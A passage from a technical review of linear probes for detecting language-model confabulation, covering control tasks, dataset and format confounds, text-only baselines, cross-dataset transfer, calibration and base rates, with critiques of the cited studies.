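Suppose a test set has 100 questions about capital cities, of which the model gets 10 wrong, and 100 about minor prizewinners, of which it gets 90 wrong. A rule that predicts failure whenever the question mentions a prize is right 90% of the time. A random wrong answer belongs to a prize question with probability 0.9, and a random right answer with probability 0.1. Counting ties as half, the rule's AUROC is

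$$0.9\times 0.9+\tfrac12\left(0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9\right)=0.90$$

A linear probe could easily learn this rule, and an AUROC of 0.90 would look reasonably good, even though the rule gives no information about the model's internals.

Shuffling all the labels, the check described earlier for leaks between training and test data, doesn't catch this. That shuffle stops topic from predicting the label, so the control probe drops to 50% and the real one seems to be 40 points better. Shuffling the labels only within each topic is more informative. Ninety of the prize questions still count as failures, though not the same ninety, so a probe that detects topic still scores about 90%. The real probe's advantage over this control is about zero, which correctly shows that it does no better than a probe that detects only topic.

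### Control tasks

The idea of comparing a probe with one trained on meaningless labels goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task on its own instead of revealing what the activations contain. Their main example was labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model.

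For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence. "Cat" might be an adverb throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

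A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to use linear probes.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to pick up in the first layer. Any confabulation probe that does well in very early layers could also be relying on word identity.

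Two later papers criticise the control-task design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates a trivial task unlike natural language, which the best possible model would solve purely by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe. Its own method reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

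The second criticism seems right, since a probe can memorise a word's label only if the word is easy to identify from the activations. This is useful for confabulation probes, because researchers want to know how easily a probe can identify a question's topic or template from the activations.

Most factual questions appear only once, so there is no repeated word to attach a random label to. But they come in groups that share a template or a source, and the control can use those groups instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to do this with probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probes could use position as a shortcut.

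One of the paper's controls gives every activation at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a margin that position cannot explain.

If the control labels are random for each question, a probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property being tested. In the example with capitals and prizes, a probe that detected only the topic would have a selectivity of 40 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too generous for this kind of control.

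### Classes that come from different datasets

The confound is complete when each class comes from a dataset of its own. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built such a case on purpose. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks that researchers commonly use for three kinds of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0, for deduction, has a passage and four answer options.
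- ARC-Challenge, for induction, has science questions with four options.
- αNLI, for abduction (inference to the best explanation), gives two observations and two possible explanations.

Linear probes on the last prompt token of Qwen3-14B identified the "reasoning mode" with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, compared with 33.3% by chance. However, a probe for the source dataset also reached 100%, because each mode corresponded to exactly one dataset. With αNLI left out, both remaining datasets had four options and the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options was not the only clue.

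Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the activations. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted its predictions from the activations. A probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%. They conclude that format accounts for the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Each label corresponds to exactly one source dataset, so the regression can predict each class's average activation, and subtracting that prediction leaves all three classes with nearly the same average. A linear probe then has almost nothing to use, as in Lee and colleagues' test without the difference of means. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model reasoned in three entirely different ways.

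Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version that omits the source dataset to future work. One of their simpler baselines looks wrong. The paper reports a score of 33.3% for a classifier given only the number of options, but it should score about 67%, because it can identify every αNLI problem and guess between the other two datasets.

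The study offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the probes. The model's written reasoning, when compared with descriptions of the three modes, fitted the intended mode 42.5% of the time, not far above chance. The study's firmest result, though, is that its design could not show that the model represents reasoning modes, however accurate the probes were on these data.

A confabulation study has the same flaw if its recalled answers come from one set of questions and its confabulated answers from another. A simple check is to train a second probe to predict which set a question came from and see whether it is as accurate as the first. It is better to match the formats, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for many different years and comparing the years the model gets right with those it gets wrong. The year is then the main clue left in the text.

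### Answers that another model wrote

A probe that uses activations from the answer can also rely on the answer's wording, which may give away the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for this problem across six benchmarks. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of the leading methods on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Their control score uses no activations. It is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. A TF-IDF vector counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that few texts contain. The score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark.

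For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took correct answers from an existing question set and told ChatGPT to write plausible false ones, up to about five words longer than the originals. Because the right and wrong answers have different authors, a probe may detect ChatGPT's writing habits instead of whether an answer is correct.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the paper's own method, a logistic regression on how the average activation over the answer changes between four upper layers. SAPLMA usually means Azaria and Mitchell's method, but here it is a linear probe on one token at one layer.

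| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (no activations) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variance of activations over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM (adds a prompt about truth) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The 0.98 is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it looks, because the similarity score needs the reference answer. Anyone who has that answer can recognise a right answer by matching it, however good the benchmark is. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would be a fairer baseline. SAPLMA's 0.54 is also puzzling if the wording reveals the label so easily. Perhaps the clue is detectable in an average over the whole answer but not at its last token.

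Better evidence comes from a rerun in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions instead of being given them. DRIFT's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. The rerun also changed which errors the probe had to detect, but a drop this large is hard to explain unless the supplied answers made the task much easier.

One method in the study, which compares each activation with a difference-of-means direction, had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class this result as an artifact. Shuffling the test labels did not reveal the problem, because the method then scored 0.500, as a sound method would.

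### What HaluBench and RAGTruth measure

Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider HaluBench and RAGTruth cleaner tests because, they say, models wrote the answers freely and graders labelled them afterwards. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench across the twelve models, which the paper presents as a real internal signal.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, describes it differently. The benchmark has about 15,000 examples from six sources. For four of these sources, GPT-4o altered correct answers as little as possible to make them conflict with the supplied document. Only the 900 examples from RAGTruth are answers that models produced naturally. The largest part, about 10,000 examples, comes from HaluEval, whose results PARALLAX discounts.

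So HaluBench, which PARALLAX treats as clean, contains a good deal of HaluEval, which it treats as contaminated, unless its 500 examples happen to leave HaluEval out. This would explain why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, while probes trained on the other four benchmarks scored between 0.31 and 0.59. It would also explain why text similarity reaches 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes it as at chance there.

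The supervised probes still beat text similarity on HaluBench by about 0.14. This margin shows that the probes can detect whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, but not that they can detect a model confabulating, since Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of these answers.

*RAGTruth* (2024) is closer to real use. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that various language models wrote from supplied documents and that people annotated by hand. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it an unsolved benchmark and report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, although their table includes two scores outside that range, 0.78 and 0.39.

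There are also reasons to doubt that the signal is missing. The study held out a fifth of its 500 RAGTruth responses for testing, about 31 of one class and 69 of the other. With a test set that small, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 by chance, so the test could easily have missed a weak signal. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained on far more examples of the same kind of task, did much better. The tables in PARALLAX are also sometimes inconsistent, with DRIFT scoring 0.55 on a medical benchmark in one table and 0.89 in another.

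PARALLAX's warning about supplied answers is still valid, largely because of the HaluEval rerun. Its figures of 0.91 and 0.43 to 0.57 are much weaker evidence about how well probes detect a model's own confabulations.

### Questions that are old but obscure

A probe applied before the model answers cannot use the wording of the answer, but it can still use the question. Kazei designed ConfabQA, the set of 784 questions that the Adenauer example comes from, to test how much can be predicted from the question alone.

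Many studies compare questions about well-known facts with questions about events after the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model answers most of the first group correctly and few of the second, so "correct" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label. A probe could then predict errors by detecting "2025" in the question. In ConfabQA, a classifier given only simple features of the question text, such as its length and any year it mentions, identifies post-cutoff questions with 95.2% accuracy.

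Kazei therefore added a third category of questions whose answers are old enough to have been in the training data but obscure enough for the model to miss. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer. The model correctly answers 62.2% of the 143 well-known questions, 33.3% of the 153 obscure ones and 19.5% of the 488 post-cutoff ones. Researchers can then test a probe on pre-cutoff questions alone, where the model still makes many errors but the date no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

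Kazei compares each probe with four baselines that use no activations:

1. TF-IDF on the words of the question.
2. Simple features such as length, year and number of capitalised words.
3. The same features plus the domain (science, history, culture or cinema).
4. All of these plus the question's category, which a person assigned as an estimate of difficulty.

The measure is the probe's margin over the best of the four. The table shows accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B, with the margin in percentage points.

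| What the probe predicts | Questions | Always the commoner class | Best baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.824 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff | 296 | 0.527 | 0.818 | 0.848 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure | 153 | 0.667 | 0.830 | 0.805 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 0.732 | 0.820 | 0.894 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff | 393 | 0.626 | 0.774 | 0.870 | +9.6 |

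In the second row, the probe beats a baseline that uses the question's surface features by only 3 points, which is within the variation between test folds. The choice of baseline matters a lot here, because the probe's 32-point lead over a constant guess would normally pass for strong evidence of self-knowledge. On obscure questions, simple features of the text do slightly better than the probe.

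The probe adds information when it predicts whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly. All 147 refusals are on post-cutoff questions, so a date is a strong hint, but the probe's margin grows when the comparison includes only those questions. In Gemma 2 2B, the margin across all failures is 16.3 points.

The refusal probe may just be detecting that the next word is "As". It works best at the last layer, immediately before the first word of the reply, and Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei's steering experiments support this interpretation. If it is right, the probe detects something about the model's computation that the question text doesn't reveal, but not a representation of not knowing.

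### The grader and the questions

Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B itself to grade the answers and produce the labels. A version of Gemini with web search regraded all 784 answers and agreed with 87% of the labels. Where it disagreed, it was usually stricter. With Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Which probe has the larger margin therefore appears to depend on the grader, though these margins are over TF-IDF alone, not the best baseline.

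Nobody had checked the reference answers to 400 of the post-cutoff questions before the experiments. An automated audit later flagged 22 of them for a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous, and it found 63 groups of near-duplicates. The questions come from 21 template files, and the cross-validation did not keep each file in one fold, so similar questions could appear in both training and test data. Kazei argues that this helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe.

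A small margin for the probe can also come from selection, because its score is the best of 29 layers, while the text score is the best of only four baselines. With shuffled labels, choosing the best layer produced an average margin of 0.6 points, and a margin of 1.3 points or more in one run out of twenty.

### A different result for Llama

Correctness probes detect much more beyond the question in some small models than in others. Kazei also tested Llama 3.2 3B on two standard question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B.

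Llama refuses 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen only 1.7%. Since a refusal counts as not correct, Llama's probe might have been detecting refusals. Excluding refusals reduced its margins only to 20.8 and 17.7 points, so most of the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that teaches it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and none has more than about 4 billion parameters.

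Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its margin when Kazei trained it on one question set and tested it on another. Here the margin is measured against always guessing the more common class, not against the best text baseline. It averaged 18.9 points within a question set and 15.2 across sets. The probe therefore learned something that transfers between question sets, but this test doesn't measure how much of that came from the text. Qwen's and Gemma's probes, when tested across sets, did worse on average than always guessing the more common class.

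The same Llama model shows almost no correctness signal on ConfabQA, where its average margin with balanced classes is 0.9 points. It gets 80.7% of the pre-cutoff questions right and 0.2% of the others, so knowing a question's category is nearly enough to predict whether the answer is right. The best baseline already reaches 91.8% on the full set, which leaves the probe little room for improvement, so a small margin can be due more to the questions than to the model.

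### Whether a text baseline can be too strict

One could reply that the question is the only input a model has for estimating whether it can answer correctly. If it uses the date or an unfamiliar name to estimate that it probably can't, those clues are part of how it estimates its own accuracy. Subtracting what they predict would then remove the signal the probe is meant to detect.

A probe can detect a real internal state and still do no better than a baseline that uses only the question text. Suppose a model refuses every question that mentions a date after 2023 and attempts all others. A probe could detect its decision to refuse perfectly, but a search for those dates in the question could too, and the probe's margin over the text baseline would then be zero. Llama comes close to this on ConfabQA. It refuses 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it fails to answer correctly, and its refusal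 probe beats the text baseline by only 2.2 points.

If the margin is zero, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the state is present, though the state may still be there. A classifier with no access to the model does just as well, so someone who only wants to predict errors gains nothing by using the probe.

The fourth baseline is harder to defend as a pure text control because it includes a person's estimate of difficulty, which Kazei calls an oracle. Without it, Qwen's correctness margin across all questions would be 4.5 points instead of 2.4. That is still small, so the objection does little to strengthen the case for the probe.

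Text baselines can also be too easy to beat, and this may be the bigger problem. Kazei's TF-IDF baseline leaves out any word that appears in only one question, which must exclude many of the names. It can't distinguish famous people from obscure ones, but a language model's activations probably reflect the difference. Some of Llama's 25 points on PopQA could come from how well known each subject is. PopQA includes popularity figures, which Kazei used to draw the sample, so adding them to the baseline would be an easy way to test this.

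A harder test would replace the text baseline with a probe on a second model's activations for the same questions. Those activations also contain information about which names are famous and which questions are difficult, but the second model has no access to what the first has stored. If its activations predict the first model's errors equally well, the signal is about the questions. Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, described earlier, suggests that a little of the signal would remain in such a test.

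## Testing probes on held-out behaviour and new datasets

A probe that relies on a shortcut in one dataset, such as topic or format, usually does worse on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Changing the test data can therefore expose a shortcut that nobody thought to put in a text baseline. The table lists five such tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test data | What stays the same | What a failure would suggest |
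|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same set | Topics, format and grader | The probe fitted noise, or the activations contain little linear information about the label |
| New entities or topics | Format and grader | The probe learned which names or topics go with errors |
| New datasets | The task of recalling facts | The probe learned one dataset's format or difficulty, or the signal differs between kinds of fact |
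| A new task, such as mathematics | The model and the meaning of "correct" | The probe detects something specific to recalling facts |
| Spontaneous answers, scored by a direction built only from contrast pairs | The state the pairs were meant to induce | The direction reflects the prompts' wording, or the induced state differs from the spontaneous one |

The order is only rough. There is no reason to expect a probe for recall to work on algebra, so failure on a new task is evidence only against the claim that the probe detects every kind of error. Failure on spontaneous answers is more serious, because a confabulation probe is meant to be used on those answers.

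Many reported scores come from a random split of one question set. If twenty of the questions are about the same obscure composer, some will land on each side of the split, and the probe can learn the composer's name instead of anything about recall. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models for academic references on 50 computer-science topics and guarded against this problem by keeping all references on a topic on the same side of the split. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B detected wrong authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs (publication identifiers) with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92. A famous paper can still come up under two topics, so this split may not separate every entity.

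### From trivia to other facts, and to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between sets of facts. They computed the difference between the mean activations for trivia questions the model answered correctly and those it answered wrongly, using each question's last token. They then applied this direction, without refitting it, to questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple arithmetic, and to GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

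They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of six models.

| Test set | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence | Direction from trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
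| Cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

In the other five models, the text-only classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA by about 0.05. On the three new sets of facts, the direction beat the classifier in 17 of the 18 comparisons across all six models. The classifier had learned patterns that only hold in TriviaQA, so a test on TriviaQA alone would have wrongly suggested that the activations add no information beyond the text.

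This is good evidence that the activations contain information that the text vectors lack or don't make easily available. It is less clear what that information is. It could be the subject's fame, since the correctly answered birth-year questions with the highest scores in Mistral-7B were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and a direction for fame would also transfer from trivia to people and cities.

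On GSM8K, the trivia direction scored 0.499 for the 70B model and no higher than 0.601 for any model. About 160 trivia questions were enough for good results on the other datasets, but GSM8K stayed near chance however many the researchers used. Directions trained separately on each dataset, including GSM8K, worked reasonably well on that dataset. The activations therefore contain some information about success on word problems that the trivia direction doesn't capture.

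The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on invented entities transferred to mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.864 on worked solutions from the same 70B model. It had an advantage because it ran on the solution itself, where an error may be visible. They used the highest token score as the score for each solution, which tends to give longer solutions higher scores. Longer solutions are probably also wrong more often, so length could account for some of the 0.864.

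### Training on one dataset or several

In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on a single dataset transferred much less well. These probes judged supplied answers rather than the model's own. After training on TruthfulQA, they had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims). The Mistral-7B probe dropped from 0.930 on TruthfulQA to 0.394.

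Cho and colleagues then trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on one they had left out. The average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were the only ones with fewer than 1 billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could explain their lower scores.

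The joint training data include both more datasets and different ones, so the comparison changes two things at once. TruthfulQA is also an unusual source because its questions are built around popular misconceptions, and a probe trained only on SciQ might have transferred better.

On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is present in this dataset but lies along a different direction. That doesn't follow, because the new probes may be detecting the style of ChatGPT, which wrote the false answers.

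Training on several datasets together doesn't always help. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on Qwen3 models' own answers to two datasets and tested them on a third. The results were poor, and only those on TriviaQA were clearly meaningful. Two datasets may be too few, or a model's own errors may vary more between datasets than supplied false answers do.

A large drop on new data can also mean that the original score was inflated. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B's activations. Its AUROC was 0.795 on RAGTruth and 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. But RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of data-to-text responses, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flags all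 data-to-text responses and no others scores 0.712. Within single tasks, the probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69, so it lost a good part of its lead over chance even without a change of dataset.

Other results fall between these extremes:

- Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but it does contain summaries, so a shared task was not enough for good transfer.
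- In *TriLens* (2026), a probe on activations averaged 0.778 on its own dataset and 0.678 across twelve pairs of different datasets. The paper's own method, which measures how uncertain the next token looks at each layer, fell only from 0.907 to 0.848.
- *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that compressing the activations into one number can be risky. For two such features, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders.
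- Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short ones. In the other direction, the gap was about 0.10 and more data did not close it.

The model matters too: among Kazei's small models, only Llama's correctness probe transferred well.

### Two explanations for failed transfer

If a probe fails on new data, the model may have only separate signals for error on different kinds of question, or it may have a general signal that the training data did not isolate.

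It is easy to construct a case where a general signal exists and transfer still fails. Let $g$ be a general signal that is $+1$ for right answers and $-1$ for wrong ones. In the training set, a second coordinate $s$, such as the familiarity of the names, is $+3$ for right answers and $-3$ for wrong ones. The difference of means then gives

$$\text{score} = g + 3s$$

Suppose that in a new dataset $s$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, whether or not the answer is right. The average scores for right and wrong answers differ by 2, but $3s$ has a standard deviation of 9, so the AUROC is about 0.56. A probe that used $g$ alone would score 1.0. Adding training data in which $s$ is unrelated to the label would let a classifier learn to ignore $s$.

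Joint training can also appear to work when there is no general signal. Suppose errors in dataset A show up only on the first coordinate and errors in dataset B only on the second. A probe with weights $(1,1)$ detects both because it combines two separate signals. Testing the probe on a dataset left out of training can reveal this. If errors there show up only on a third coordinate, the probe will score at chance.

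Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general directions exist. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe transferred well to the other four kinds, but AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

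Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of data fails to find it. But the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, so it could have combined several specific directions, as they acknowledge. Cho and colleagues' results are better evidence for a general signal because their test datasets were not in the training data, though those datasets cover only supplied answers and a few related tasks.

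Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from the similarity of two probes' directions, weighted by how activations vary in the test data. This is partly to be expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well.

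The study of fake citations gives the strongest support for separate signals. A probe trained on one field of a reference, such as the title, had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields, even though the model and the references were the same. But each probe was trained on only one kind of text, which could also explain the failure. The training data for the year probe, for example, did not include the variation found in authors' names. Training on four fields and testing on the fifth would help to distinguish between these explanations.

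Transfer also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well. Researchers who test only one early layer could wrongly conclude that the model has no general signal.

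### Spontaneous answers and contrast-pair directions

In the strongest test, researchers would build a direction from contrast pairs and fix its layer, sign and threshold. They would then ask the model ordinary questions, without telling it to recall or invent anything. Finally, they would label the answers separately and check whether the direction's scores match the labels.

Confabulation studies rarely do this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues, and Kazei train their probes on labelled spontaneous answers, so their results can't show whether an induced state resembles a spontaneous one. Cho and colleagues train and test on supplied answers. Ardoin and colleagues built a direction from pairs but took their test labels from the prompts rather than the model's answers.

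In the closest result on factual answers, Lee and colleagues built a direction from supplied right and wrong answers, but it did no better than chance on a model's own answers. Their pairs contrasted true text with false text, so pairs that contrast recall with confabulation might work better.

Studies of lying come closer to the full test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains probes on pairs in which the model's reply is identical and only the user's message differs, then applies them to false statements by censored Chinese models. Ying and colleagues took probes trained on plain statements and tested them on a model's own replies in scenarios that encouraged it to deceive. The probes transferred to some scenarios but not others. However, a model can lie only if it has the truth stored, so even a perfect lie detector might miss confabulation.

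Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) instead selected a direction by how much adding it to the activations changed the model's tendency to abstain, then used it to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. In their study, "unanswerable" means that a supplied passage lacks the answer, not that the model's memory lacks it.

### Probes against output confidence

A probe is most useful in practice if it detects errors that the model's output confidence misses. *Detection Without Correction* compared probes with output confidence on the same answers to 500 trivia questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.671 for the best probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the results table gives 0.761 against 0.660, although the abstract gives a larger gap. The probes had higher AUROCs only in the two smallest models, which had under 200 million parameters.

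These probes had few training questions and might have performed better with more. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on about 25,000 answers, and those probes usually beat output confidence.

The advantage of an activation-based score over asking the model directly can also depend on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared their activation-based score with P(True), the probability a model gives to an answer being true when asked. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, about the same as the activation-based score (0.91 to 0.97). On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and the activation-based score had 0.93. Models may state TruthfulQA's misconceptions with confidence, so a large advantage there is weak evidence of an advantage on ordinary questions.

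A more informative test is whether a probe improves predictions that already use output confidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the model's reasoning, activations did little to improve predictions across questions when the baseline already included token probabilities and question difficulty. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both answers.

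### Calibration

If someone wants to treat a probe's output as a probability, a good AUROC is not enough. The probe also needs to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers into bins by predicted probability and average the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{mean prediction}_b\,\right|$$

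Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 50 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

Probes are often much better calibrated than the confidence a model states in words. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a logistic regression probe at the last token before Qwen3-14B's answer had an ECE of 0.015 on trivia questions, against 0.178 for stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a model that predicts future events had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two new sources.

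These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it learned from labelled answers how often the model is right, while the stated confidence had no such correction. A predictor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Qwen3-14B answered 72.9% of the trivia questions correctly, so a predictor that always outputs 0.729 would have an ECE of about zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

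Recalibration can correct the probabilities from either kind of score. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases. Both need labelled answers like those the probe will be used on, and neither can fix a poor ranking.

### Base rates

The share of false alarms among a probe's flags depends heavily on how common confabulation is. Suppose a probe catches 80% of confabulations and falsely flags 10% of sound answers. If a share $p$ of all answers are confabulated, the share of flags that are right is

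$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

Out of 1,000 answers, the counts are as follows.

| | Half confabulated | 5% confabulated |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Sound answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |

The probe and its AUROC are the same in both columns. If 5% of answers are confabulated, the probe can falsely flag only about 1% of sound answers if 80% of its flags are to be correct. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for the 70B model catches 65% of invented entities in long answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of entities were invented, only a quarter of its flags would be correct.

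Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of errors than ordinary use would. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), for example, tests medical probes on one right and one wrong version of each fact. Positive rates also vary widely between real datasets. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 53% for PsiloQA and 5.6% for RAGTruth.

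A change in the base rate also makes a calibrated probe miscalibrated. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data where half the answers are confabulated, and it assigns an answer a 0.80 probability of being confabulated, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of answers are confabulated and nothing else changes, the odds become 4 to 19, and the correct probability is 0.17.

### Selective answering

One use for a probe is to withhold the answers it flags. In the example with 5% confabulations, withholding all 135 flagged answers leaves 865, of which 10 are confabulated. The confabulation rate falls from 5% to 1.2%, but users lose a tenth of the sound answers. When half the answers are confabulated, 18% of those that remain after withholding are still confabulated.

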